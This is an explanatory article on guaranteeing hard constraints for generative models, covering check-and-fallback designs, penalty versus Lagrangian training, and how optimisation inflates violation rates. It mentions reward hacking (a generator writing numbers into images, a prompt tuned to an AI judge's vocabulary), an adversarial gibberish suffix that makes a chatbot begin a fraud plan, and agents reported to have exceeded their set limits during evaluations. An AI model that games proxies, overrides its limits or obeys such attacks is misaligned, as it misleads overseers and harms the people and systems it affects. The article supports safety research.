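# Hard constraint guarantees for generative models whose outputs are optimised or attacked

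## What a guarantee on generated output has to state

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new objects of the same kind, such as text, images, molecules or robot motions. Many of these objects have to stay within limits. A robot's path must miss the people and furniture around it, and a health chatbot should not hand out a plan for tax fraud. Training on good examples makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) found that the commands of a published robot policy, which had learned from smooth demonstrations, exceeded a smoothness threshold an average of 14 times per episode.

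A guarantee replaces such a count with an argument. It states its assumptions and shows that, if they hold, the outputs stay inside the limit even when someone optimises them, attacks the system, or uses it in conditions unlike those in its training data. How useful the argument is depends heavily on its exact wording, and understanding that wording requires a rough idea of how the models work.

### Noise refined in steps, text one token at a time

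A diffusion model turns random noise into an output gradually. During training, engineers add noise to real data, an image for instance, until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to run that corruption backwards. To generate something new, the sampler draws a fresh array of random numbers and applies the network again and again, often around 100 times. Gadginmath and colleagues write one step as

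x_next = x − f(x, t)·Δt + g(t)·√Δt·ξ

Here x is the current array, and t is the time, which decreases from T (pure noise) to 0 (the finished output). The network supplies the direction f, ξ is newly drawn noise, and g(t) sets how much of that noise is added at time t.

Flow matching, a closely related method, sets g to zero. The starting array is then the only source of randomness, and the remaining steps deterministically follow the directions that the network supplies. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) summarises the difference between the two families as "noise or no noise". *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the deterministic process for images, where each step yields a slightly less noisy image than the one before.

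In both families, the early steps settle the coarse layout and the late steps fill in detail. This matters because most limits are meaningful only for the finished object. Conservation of mass, for example, can't sensibly be checked on an array that is still mostly noise. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, observe that a constraint function evaluated on a half-denoised array can be ill-conditioned or undefined.

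A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The sampler picks one, appends it, and repeats until it picks an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) write this as L(y|x), the likelihood of answer y given prompt x. The sampler does not normally change earlier tokens, so a few early tokens can leave no acceptable way to finish.

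The division between the two kinds of data is not strict. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) also covers diffusion models for text and molecules. These models start from a sequence of masked or random tokens and refine it over many steps.

### A path around a pillar

Suppose a model plans paths for a wheeled robot in a room with a round pillar. The robot's centre must stay at least 1 metre from the pillar's centre, which allows for the robot's width. An output x is a list of waypoints joined by straight lines. The function h(x) is the smallest distance between any point on the path and the pillar's centre, minus 1 metre.

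The feasible set is the set of outputs that respect the limit, here all paths x with h(x) at least 0. A hard constraint is a limit that no returned output may break, even for higher quality or reward, so a path with h(x) below 0 is excluded even if it halves the journey. A penalty term is a weaker restriction that the designer adds to the objective to make violations score worse, as in path length plus ten times the depth of the intrusion. An optimiser can still choose a path that breaks the limit if the shortcut saves more than the penalty adds. The violation rate is the probability that an output lies outside the feasible set.

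The guarantee has to cover "any point of the path" because a test of the waypoints alone can miss a collision. If one waypoint is 1.1 metres to the left of the pillar's centre and the next is 1.1 metres to the right, both pass that test, but the line between them runs through the pillar.

Other authors express the same idea differently. Christopher and colleagues describe the feasible set as the outputs that satisfy every one of a list of yes-or-no conditions. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, who work on fluid equations and weather, use a function c(x) that equals 0 exactly when the constraint holds. Computed values are rarely exactly zero, so their experiments count a sample as feasible when c(x) is at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ for one system and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for another. Any claim about the limit should state these tolerances, because they are part of it.

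### Four strengths of claim

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is that every output complies. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for robots that must drive through tight spaces and halt inside a goal region. If the verifier accepts a motion program, the robot moves safely, brakes safely and stops in the goal region for every starting state, geometric uncertainty and disturbance within the declared bounds. This guarantee is not probabilistic, but it depends on several assumptions.

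A weaker claim allows violations but bounds their rate for every input. Emde and colleagues require that for every prompt x, including prompts written by an attacker, the likelihood L(y|x) of a forbidden answer y stays below some small ε. For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, they recommend an ε of about one in a billion. This bound applies to each forbidden answer separately. The total violation rate is the sum of the likelihoods of all forbidden answers, and Emde and colleagues concede that there are far too many to add up in practice.

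The third kind of claim bounds only the average violation rate over inputs from a fixed distribution. It usually relies on conformal risk control, which *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies to losses such as a safety-violation rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a version for language models. This version scores each model output for reliability, uses examples with known answers to pick a threshold, and returns only outputs that score above it. With high probability over the choice of examples, the average error among returned outputs stays below the target.

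An average violation rate can hide concentrated failures. For example, a chatbot with a violation rate of 1% could fail on every question about one topic if that topic made up 1% of its traffic. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact coverage conditional on the input is generally impossible to obtain from finite samples, so more careful statistics cannot turn the average into a guarantee for each input. Emde and colleagues instead get their per-prompt bound from the construction of the algorithm, which compares each answer with a second model that is not given the prompt.

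A report that no violation occurred in tests is the weakest claim of all. For example, a hypothetical system that violates its limit in 1% of independent trials would still show no violations in more than a third of 100-trial runs.

A guarantee should state whether it covers an idealised algorithm or the code that runs, because the evidence for each can differ. Gadginmath and colleagues prove that their sampler ends in the feasible set for every sequence of random noise, as long as each step satisfies an exact condition. For most constraints that condition can't be solved in closed form, so their code enforces a linear approximation, and they say they have no bound on the accumulated error. Their "100% constraint satisfaction" is therefore proven for the idealised sampler, while for the code it is a test result, with no violations in any experiment.

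### Three pressures

The strength of a claim matters most when something pushes against it, and the pushes come from different directions.

Optimisation pressure is any training, search or selection that favours outputs with a higher score. It can lead to violations even when nobody intends harm. For example, if an engineer asks for the shortest of a thousand candidate paths, the shortest ones tend to graze a pillar or cut through it. A low violation rate for a single draw is therefore little evidence of how often the selected output will violate the constraint.

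An adversary chooses inputs to cause a violation. Emde and colleagues give the example of a health chatbot that refuses a request for help with tax fraud, but begins a five-point plan when the user appends a string of gibberish. A claim about average inputs gives no protection against inputs chosen this way. A bound for every prompt still holds, but it applies to each draw separately, so someone who can draw a million answers and keep the worst has a million chances to get a violation.

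Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or outputs a method encounters in use and those it was trained or calibrated on. In *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025), a plain diffusion policy failed to pick up a mug when there were obstacles absent from its training data, while the same kind of policy coupled to a safety filter completed the task without a collision. Statistical guarantees can also fail under distribution shift. Kotte applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another, in cases where the model's underlying error rate exceeded the target, and the thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

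Enforcing a limit can itself cause a distribution shift. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters for robot policies in simulation. One steered the robot away from a moving object and into positions that were not in the policy's training data, and the robot completed 4% of tasks on average. The other slowed or stopped the robot along its intended path, and the robot completed 69%.

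### What to write down

A guarantee has to state the limit, the space in which it is measured, the threat model, the strength of the claim, and what the system returns when it finds no compliant output. Strength was discussed above, and the other four go wrong in different ways.

A limit needs a definition that a machine can evaluate, and that definition seldom matches exactly what people care about. Christopher and colleagues report perfect adherence to a non-toxicity constraint for generated molecules, where "non-toxic" means that the molecule passes five chosen filters for suspicious chemical fragments. Römer and colleagues take two definitions of "safe" from an industrial standard. Under one, the robot must stop before any contact with a person can occur, and under the other, it may touch people as long as its kinetic energy stays below thresholds for pain and injury. Gadginmath and colleagues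 note that their theorem guarantees that the output lies in the set where h(x) is at least 0, but not that this set captures the intended idea of safety. The mismatch is greater when h is itself a learned model, as it must be for a limit like "no offensive images".

A guarantee also has to state the space in which the constraint is measured, which is easier to overlook. Many image generators refine a compressed code, which a decoder then turns into pixels. When Gadginmath and colleagues tried their method on such a generator, exact satisfaction of the constraint in the compressed space did not carry over to the image, because the decoder distorts the constraint's boundary. A similar problem arises with time in robotics. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) criticises earlier planners that keep each successive denoising step inside a safe set, arguing that denoising steps are not moments of the robot's motion,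 so the trajectory the robot executes is not certified. For the path around the pillar, the designer has to say whether the 1 metre applies to the planned line or to the path the wheels actually take.

A threat model states what an adversary can see and choose. Emde and colleagues let the attacker use any string as the prompt. In robotics, where there may be no adversary, a list of bounded disturbances serves the same purpose. Römer and colleagues assume known bounds on the speed of nearby objects and on errors in measuring them. If a thrown ball exceeds the speed bound, the proof is still correct but its guarantee no longer applies.

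A guarantee also has to state what happens when the search for a feasible output fails. Christopher and colleagues guarantee feasibility for convex sets, meaning sets that contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The paths that avoid a pillar do not form a convex set, because a path halfway between one on its left and one on its right can run through it. On maps modelled on practical buildings, their planner still found collision-free routes for three robots in every case, for six in 96% and for nine in 93%. These are strong results for a hard problem, but someone installing nine robots would want to know what the robots do in the other 7% of cases.

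### Generate, check, or fall back

The simplest design that answers all of this fits in three steps.

1. Draw a candidate x from the model.
2. Run the check. If x passes, return it and stop.
3. After N failures, return a default output that is known to be safe.

Every output leaves the system either at step 2, after passing the check, or at step 3, as the default. Both kinds of output are in the feasible set, so every output complies. This proof does not depend on the model's weights, the prompt, the reward or the distribution of the candidates. Even an optimiser that retrains the model against a score that favours violations, or an attacker who writes every prompt, can change only which feasible outputs come out and how often the default appears.

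Robotics already uses this separation. In the design of Zheng and colleagues, the planner that proposes motions is untrusted, and a separate verifier re-establishes every safety obligation from the original task. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), executing a vision-language model's plans directly was safe in 16% of cases from a chosen set of starting positions, compared with 100% when the robot followed trajectories with a verified tracking controller.

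The proof leans on three conditions, and each is easy to lose.

The check must never pass a bad path, though it may reject a good one. Engineers call such a check sound, and they often achieve soundness by rounding every uncertainty outwards. If the check sometimes passes a violating output, optimisation will favour those mistakes whenever they score well. The algorithm of Emde and colleagues has the same outline as the three steps above, including "Abstained" as its default, but its test compares the likelihoods of two models instead of deciding whether an answer is forbidden, so the result is a bounded probability.

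The default has to be safe when it is used. A fixed refusal will usually do for a chatbot, but doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice for a robot moving at speed. Zheng and colleagues warn that withholding a new command preserves safety only if the current state still has a valid stop. Römer and colleagues therefore prepare the default in advance. Their filter joins the next short stretch of motion to a braking manoeuvre and computes every position that the robot and the objects around it could reach in that time. The robot executes the stretch only if the combination passes the safety check. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that did pass. Since the robot starts in a safe state and never moves without a verified stop available, every step is safe by induction.

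Finally, no output may bypass the check or be changed after passing it, though choosing among outputs that have passed is safe. Smoothing the path, converting it to lower numerical precision, or letting a second program command the motors directly can look harmless but undermine the guarantee. Zheng and colleagues attach to each certificate a digital fingerprint of the task and the map data behind it, so that nobody can reuse an old certificate after the room has changed. When their planner repairs a motion that narrowly missed the goal, the same verifier checks the repaired version.

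The design does not guarantee a useful output. If a fraction p of the model's candidates is feasible, the system needs 1/p draws on average to find one. If, for illustration, one sample in 10,000 is feasible, the system needs about 10,000 draws. With a cap of 1,000 draws, it would return the default nine times in ten, and a 99% chance of success would require about 46,000 draws. The robot policy that Gadginmath and colleagues tested needs about 47 milliseconds per sample, so 10,000 draws in sequence would take nearly eight minutes, while the robot needs a command every tenth of a second. An exact equation, such as the conservation of mass, typically leaves a feasible set of zero volume, which random draws never hit. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe use rejection to obtain a reference answer because it preserves the model's relative probabilities among feasible outputs, but only for two-dimensional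 problems and with a small tolerance.

A cautious check can reduce the number of tasks a system completes with a guarantee. In one comparison by Zheng and colleagues, an existing planner found routes for 119 of 139 tasks, but only 13 of those routes earned a certificate. Their own planner, which takes the certificate into account as it searches, found certified routes for 61 of the 139 tasks within 15 seconds. It found no certified route for the other 78 in that time, which does not show that those tasks are impossible.

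A weaker guarantee still requires withholding some outputs. Kotte shows that if a model's average error is μ and the target is α, with errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1, any method that only withholds outputs must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them. With an error of 24% and a target of 10%, that is at least 15.6% of answers. When α is zero, the formula gives μ, which is the share withheld when a single draw is checked exactly and every violating output is withheld.

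A generator needs fewer draws to pass the final check if more of its candidates are feasible. A sampler can move each candidate to the nearest feasible point, steer the denoising steps away from the boundary, or exclude tokens that would break a rule. The final check can stay in place with all of these methods, and a generator whose candidates are feasible half the time needs two draws on average to pass it.

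## Why a penalty term does not guarantee the limit

Adding a penalty term is a common way to train a neural network to respect a limit, because the engineer only has to change the score that training already minimises. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty with a fixed coefficient is often the wrong choice when the limit is non-negotiable. Their case starts from the difference between two problems. The constrained problem is

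minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the quantity to reduce, such as path length or prediction error, g(x) is the quantity under restriction, and ε is the highest level allowed. During training, x stands for the network's weights. When someone optimises a single output, x is that output. The fixed-penalty version is

minimise f(x) + c·g(x)

where the engineer picks the coefficient c in advance. The level ε no longer appears anywhere, so the level that g(x) reaches is a by-product of c.

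### When a correct coefficient exists

For some problems, the constrained and penalised versions have the same solution. Suppose f and g are both convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Under mild conditions, there is a number λ*, called the Lagrange multiplier, such that the solution of the constrained problem also minimises f(x) + λ*·g(x). If f is strictly convex, that solution is the only minimiser. λ* is the rate at which the lowest achievable f would fall if the limit were loosened slightly.

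For example, minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1 gives x = 1. The penalised objective (x − 2)² + c·x has its minimum at x = 2 − c/2, so c = 2 gives the same answer. A coefficient of 1 gives x = 1.5, which breaks the limit, and a coefficient of 3 gives x = 0.5, which is stricter than necessary. An engineer who knows the right coefficient, λ*, can use a penalty and get the correct solution, but λ* is rarely known before someone has solved the constrained problem.

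### A problem that no coefficient solves

If a problem is not convex, it may have no correct penalty coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate this with the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. Since cos x falls as x grows, the solution is the largest x that the limit allows, which is π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

The penalised objective, cos x + c·sin x, equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. It is concave in between, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. For every c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For every c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x takes its worst value, 1. At c = 1 the two ends tie. Setting c to the true multiplier, about 0.58, doesn't help, because the penalised objective then has its maximum at π/6, the constrained optimum.

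The penalty fails because of the shape of the trade-off curve. With cos x on one axis and sin x on the other, the possible results form a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Points with the same penalised score lie on a straight line, and c sets its slope. Minimising the score moves this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the curve. Because the quarter circle bulges away from the origin, the last contact is at an end. In a convex problem the curve bends towards the origin, so for any point on it, some slope makes the last contact there.

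The same problem arises without trigonometry, in a choice among three designs. Suppose they have costs of 10, 8 and 2 and emissions of 0, 1 and 2, and the limit on emissions is 1. The second design is the best one permitted. Its penalised cost is lower than the first design's only if c is below 2, and lower than the third's only if c is above 6, so no value of c makes it the optimum.

### The cost of searching

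Even if a good coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and required that at most 50% of its weights be active. They started with coefficients of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the weights active, and then repeatedly halved the interval between them on a logarithmic scale. The next five runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%. They stopped there because they accepted any result within one percentage point of the target, although 50.5% still exceeds the limit.

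Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so this experiment is evidence of how much compute the search takes, but not of any accuracy lost by overshooting. Each run took about eight minutes on this toy problem. For a large model, seven runs could require too much compute.

A second experiment does show a loss of accuracy from overshooting the limit. A simple classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Of 20 penalty coefficients between 0 and 100, the 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to about 75% or more. The feasible result closest to the limit had an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for a method that met the limit almost exactly. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient.

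### Letting the coefficient adapt

The method that reached 84% was the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the coefficient during training. It is based on the function

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ·(g(x) − ε), with λ at least 0

and looks for a point where x minimises L and λ maximises it. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Measure the excess g(x) − ε and replace λ with max(0, λ + η·(g(x) − ε)), where η is a small step size.
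3. Take one ordinary training step on f(x) + λ·g(x), then go back to step 2.

The coefficient grows while g(x) is above the limit ε and shrinks while g(x) is below it. It can settle at a positive value only if g(x) equals ε, and at zero only if g(x) is at most ε, so the process can't settle on an x that breaks the limit. A fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero. In the classification experiment, 15 of 20 values of η brought the average to within a tenth of a percentage point of 70%, and the extra computation increased run time by about 5%.

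On the cosine problem, however, this simple version fails. For any fixed λ, the function L has the same arched shape as the penalised objective, so the training steps push x away from π/6. Depending on the limit, x either swings back and forth around the solution or gets stuck at an end of the interval. Ramirez and colleagues solved this by damping the updates of λ. The damped rule is

λ_new = max(0, λ + η·(g(x) − ε) + ω·(g(x) − g(x_previous)))

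If the excess is shrinking, the last term is negative and slows the growth of λ before it overshoots. This is called proportional-integral (PI) control. With η = 0.3 and a damping setting of 40, x reached the correct solution within 1,000 steps at every limit tested, and λ reached the true multiplier.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains why damping works. It proves that damping has the same stable solutions as the augmented Lagrangian method, a technique from around 1969. That method adds a squared term, (k/2)·(g(x) − ε)², to L when the limit is broken or nearly binding. The squared term curves upwards, and a large enough k makes it outweigh the downward curve of the arch. In the cosine example, any k above about 1.54 turns the local maximum at π/6 into a local minimum.

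The theorem requires every binding limit to have a multiplier strictly above zero, and the gradients of the binding limits to be linearly independent. The solution must also pass a second-derivative test showing that nearby permitted points are worse. Finally, the damping must be strong enough, but the required strength depends on the unknown solution, and too much damping makes the problem ill-conditioned and can slow convergence.

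Most importantly, the guarantee is local, because the method converges only if it starts close enough to a solution. In the cosine example, if x lands exactly on π/2, it stays there however large λ becomes, because sin x is flat there and the penalty's gradient is zero. x still violates the limit, even though a solution exists. Someone who trains a large network usually can't tell whether the starting point was close enough, so they have to measure g(x) at the end to know whether the limit holds.

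### Penalties on the violation itself

The penalty criticised so far charges for g(x) even when x is well within the limit. Classical penalty methods charge only for the excess, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt them from their criticism. The exact penalty method minimises

f(x) + ρ·max(0, g(x) − ε)

*A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the rule that the penalty coefficient ρ must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier. For convex problems in which some point strictly satisfies the limits, the penalised and constrained problems have exactly the same minimisers when ρ meets this condition. For non-convex problems, the rule applies only near a given solution.

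This method can solve the cosine problem. Once ρ is above 0.58, π/6 has a lower score than all nearby points, and once ρ is above about 1.73, it has the lowest score in the whole interval. Between these two values, π/2 still scores lower than π/6, so a thorough optimiser would return a point that violates the constraint. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) gives general conditions under which one finite coefficient is enough. The penalised objective must grow without bound far from the origin, and the constraints must satisfy a regularity condition at every best solution. For inequalities, this condition requires a direction that leads strictly inside all the binding limits.

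The sharp corner in max(0, ·) is essential because, as *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) shows, a smooth penalty is in general not exact at any finite coefficient. A squared excess, for example, has zero slope at the boundary, so a tiny step past it adds almost no penalty while still improving the objective. With a penalty of 50 times the squared excess, the minimum in the cosine example has sin x at about 0.506. Increasing the coefficient tenfold reduces the overshoot to about 0.0006, but no finite coefficient removes it.

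The robot from the previous section used an exact penalty of this kind. Its score was the path length plus ten times the depth of the intrusion, and lower was better. The intrusion can be at most 1 metre deep, so the penalty never exceeds 10. If the way around the pillar is 15 metres longer than the way through it, the path with the best score goes through the pillar. A coefficient of 20 would fix this map but fail on one where the detour adds 25 metres. A generative model is used on many maps or prompts, and a single coefficient would have to exceed the largest multiplier among all of them, including those nobody has seen yet.

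The corner also causes trouble for optimisers in practice. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) chose this kind of penalty because their Lagrangian updates oscillated. With a small coefficient, their optimiser could drift out of the feasible set, so they added separate steps that reduce g until the limit holds again. They note that even with these steps, the method cannot guarantee exact feasibility.

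### Limits that hold only on average

Even if the optimiser succeeds and the training constraint holds exactly, the constraint usually bounds only an average over the model's output distribution, so individual outputs can exceed the limit. In an example from Gaurav and colleagues, an average limit of 3 units of energy allows some trajectories to use more.

When a limit applies only to the average output, the best solution can include outputs that violate it. In the cosine example, a generator could return 0 half the time and π/2 the other half. Its averages of sin x and cos x are both 0.5, so it meets the limit on average and scores much better than the 0.87 at π/6. No other generator that meets the average limit does better, yet half of this one's outputs have a sin x of 1, twice the permitted value.

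*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from rewards. It proves that for constraints on accumulated rewards, the best multipliers give a tight bound on the best achievable result. However, a fixed weighting may still fail to produce the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no linear combination of the rewards produces it. The cosine problem with random outputs shows how this can happen. At c = 1, the two ends and all mixtures of them have the same score, so the weighting can't single out the half-and-half mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multipliers an input to the policy and keep updating them while it runs, which provably yields actions from the optimal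 policy, though the limits still apply to accumulated totals.

Language models show the same gap between averages and individual outputs. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then uses Lagrangian updates to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet even this average limit.

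In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the underlying problem "safety compensation". They count an answer as safe if its harm score is at most 0. If one answer scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, which meets the constraint even though the second answer is unsafe. If every answer scored either −10 or 5, up to two thirds could be unsafe without the average exceeding the limit.

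In tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Safe RLHF had an average harm score of −12.50, far below the limit of 0, but only 90.58% of its answers met the limit individually. On a largely different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 51.16% of the model's answers safe. The harm scores come from the same model that supplied the training signal, which may make them too favourable.

Peng and colleagues replace the harm score C with max(0, C), so that very safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones. Because the new scores are never negative, their average is zero only if every score is zero, apart from cases of probability zero. Constraining the average to zero is therefore equivalent to limiting each answer. The share of compliant answers rose to 96.08% as judged by the harm-scoring model and 72.03% as judged by GPT-4, with higher helpfulness scores than under Safe RLHF.

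The remaining violations are to be expected. The equivalence requires a coefficient that can grow without bound, but the training code caps it and estimates the violations from small batches. The constraint also can't be met with any margin, because an average of max(0, C) can't be negative, and the usual theory of multipliers relies on such a margin. Finally, a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampler excludes some tokens, training can make a forbidden answer very rare but not impossible.

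A constraint met in training may also fail on new data. Ramirez and colleagues list this as a counterargument to their position and reply that penalties have the same weakness. Their reply supports training with constraints, but neither method guarantees that a deployed model will meet the constraint, because training only sets the weights and nothing checks g when the model samples its outputs.

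### Penalties during sampling

A penalty can also act during generation, when it can respond to the particular output being made. In gradient-based guidance, at each denoising step, the sampler computes how the penalty would change with each number in the half-finished array. It then adds a small push in the direction that reduces the penalty. The engineer doesn't need to retrain the model and can change the limit from one request to the next.

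Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-Aware Generation*, tested a guidance method called DiffusionPDE on two physical systems. Each generated solution had to start from a prescribed initial state and obey a conservation law. For a reaction–diffusion equation, the error in the initial state was 0.080 with guidance and 0.082 with no enforcement. Projection methods, which replace a point with the nearest feasible one, reduced the error to zero. For a fluid-flow equation, guidance reduced the initial-state error from 0.13 to 0.12, but the reported violation of the conservation law was ten times larger than without guidance.

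These figures come from researchers comparing a baseline with their own method, and a stronger penalty might have done better. But no setting would guarantee that the output stays within the limit. The learned direction may point out of the feasible set while the penalty pushes back in, and the sampler stops after a fixed number of steps, even if the output is still infeasible. If the penalty is a squared excess, its gradient shrinks to zero as the output approaches the boundary from outside. Around an obstacle, the gradient can also push a path into a position where every small change makes the violation worse.

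Liang and colleagues also tested FlexDock, which predicts how a drug molecule fits into a protein. Its developers trained it with penalty terms and added a rejection step at the end. On 363 test cases, 20% of its predictions passed a set of physical plausibility checks when it generated one candidate in two steps. When it generated ten candidates in ten steps each, 81% passed and about one in five still failed.

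### When a penalty is the right choice

Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences, regularisers, and quantities with no meaningful threshold. The KL penalty that discourages reward hacking by keeping a fine-tuned model close to its reference model often belongs in this group. Few people could name a distance at which the model becomes unacceptable, so a hard limit would be more precise than the problem justifies.

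They also accept that fixed penalties are convenient and often give adequate results, while constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and damping adds settings to tune. Their strongest reply is about accountability. If a specification requires a fairness gap of zero, anyone can check the trained model against it and see if the requirement changes. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. This is a good reason to write down ε even if training uses a penalty.

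In control engineering, a penalty can be better than a hard constraint even for a serious limit. Model predictive control repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion and executes only the first command. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that disturbances or model errors can put the system in a state where no plan satisfies every limit. A controller with hard constraints then has no command to send and needs a backup controller. If the limits are penalties instead, the planning problem always has a solution.

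*Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) uses an exact penalty for this purpose. With a large enough coefficient, the controller's plan is identical to the hard-constrained one whenever some plan satisfies all the limits. When none does, the controller returns a plan that breaks some of them, with a penalty that depends on the chosen coefficients. The bounds on the command about to be executed remain hard. Such a controller suits a tank whose level may briefly exceed its target range, but not a robot that must never touch a person.

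## How optimisation makes rare violations common

Optimisation can make a violation common even if it was too rare to show up in testing. How far the violation rate can rise depends on the restraint placed on the optimiser. Some restraints keep a low rate low, but the most popular one, a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, gives a weak guarantee.

### Reward hacking

Developers cannot easily measure what people want from a picture or an answer, so they optimise a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. The proxy may be a neural network trained on human ratings, or a rule such as "software can read the sign in the picture". Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without bringing the output closer to what people want, or while making it worse.

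He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, formally define a hackable proxy for image generators. A proxy is hackable if some model that maximises the average proxy reward over its outputs has a lower average true reward than the model before optimisation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proposes checking for hacking during optimisation by looking for steps where the proxy rises while an independent measure of quality falls. This test misses tricks that raise the proxy and leave quality unchanged. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

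An inaccurate proxy is not always hackable. As Wahi points out, a proxy that overstates every output's quality by the same amount still ranks the outputs correctly. Only errors that rank a bad output above a good one make a proxy hackable.

Image generators showed such errors early on. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a model rewarded for drawing a requested number of animals, as judged by a vision-language model. The generator learned to write the number into the picture, and one image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. In another run, the model was rewarded for images that are hard to compress and ended up producing pure noise. The paper concluded that there was no general-purpose way to prevent this. In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which agents exceeded their set limits during evaluations and affected real computer systems.

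A violation of a hard constraint, such as the robot's shortcut through the pillar, can be a reward hack too.

### How far a small violation rate can rise

For a given prompt, let p be the violation rate of the reference model π₀ and q the violation rate of the optimised model π.

The simplest useful restraint is a cap on how much likelier any output can become. If π(x) is at most M·π₀(x) for every output x, adding up this inequality over all the violating outputs gives

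q ≤ M·p

The reward does not appear in this argument, so the bound holds for any proxy, however wrong.

Best-of-n selection has a bound of the same form. The system draws n outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return a violation only if at least one of the n draws is a violation, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n·p. The worst case is when violating outputs outscore all others.

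A limit on the KL divergence works differently. The KL divergence of π from π₀ is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over outputs drawn from π. Because it is an average of logarithms, it can stay moderate even when a few outputs become enormously likelier. To find out what a budget of D nats implies for violations, ignore everything about an output except whether it breaks the limit. Merging outcomes into groups never increases the KL divergence, so the two-outcome version must also stay within the budget:

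q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

The bound is the largest q that satisfies this inequality. It is the tightest bound possible from D alone, because a model can reach it exactly. That model multiplies the probability of every violating output by one factor and that of every other output by another.

Suppose the reference model breaks the limit once in a million outputs. The table compares three restraints that all keep the KL divergence to about 5 nats.

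| Restraint | Highest possible violation rate |
|---|---|
| No output becomes more than 148 times likelier | 0.015% |
| Best-of-403 selection | 0.04% |
| KL divergence of at most 5 nats, with no other restriction | 41% |

Beirami and colleagues proved a bound, quoted by Wahi, that best-of-n moves at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats of KL divergence from the reference model. For n = 403 this is about 5.0 nats, the same distance as the KL budget allows. The worst violation rate under the KL budget is still about a thousand times the worst rate under best-of-403.

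A rougher form of the KL bound makes the reason visible. The terms in the inequality that do not involve p add up to at least −ln 2, or about −0.69, so

q ≤ (D + 0.69)/ln(1/p)

Under a KL budget, the bound on the violation rate depends on the violation's original probability p only through its logarithm. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes 13.8 nats, and a budget of 5 nats covers a good part of that. If the engineers first make violations another million times rarer, so that p is one in a trillion, the same budget still allows a rate of about 20%. Under a cap on the probability ratio, the same reduction in p would lower the bound by a factor of a million. Keeping the rate below 0.1% when p is one in a million requires a KL budget of only about 0.006 nats.

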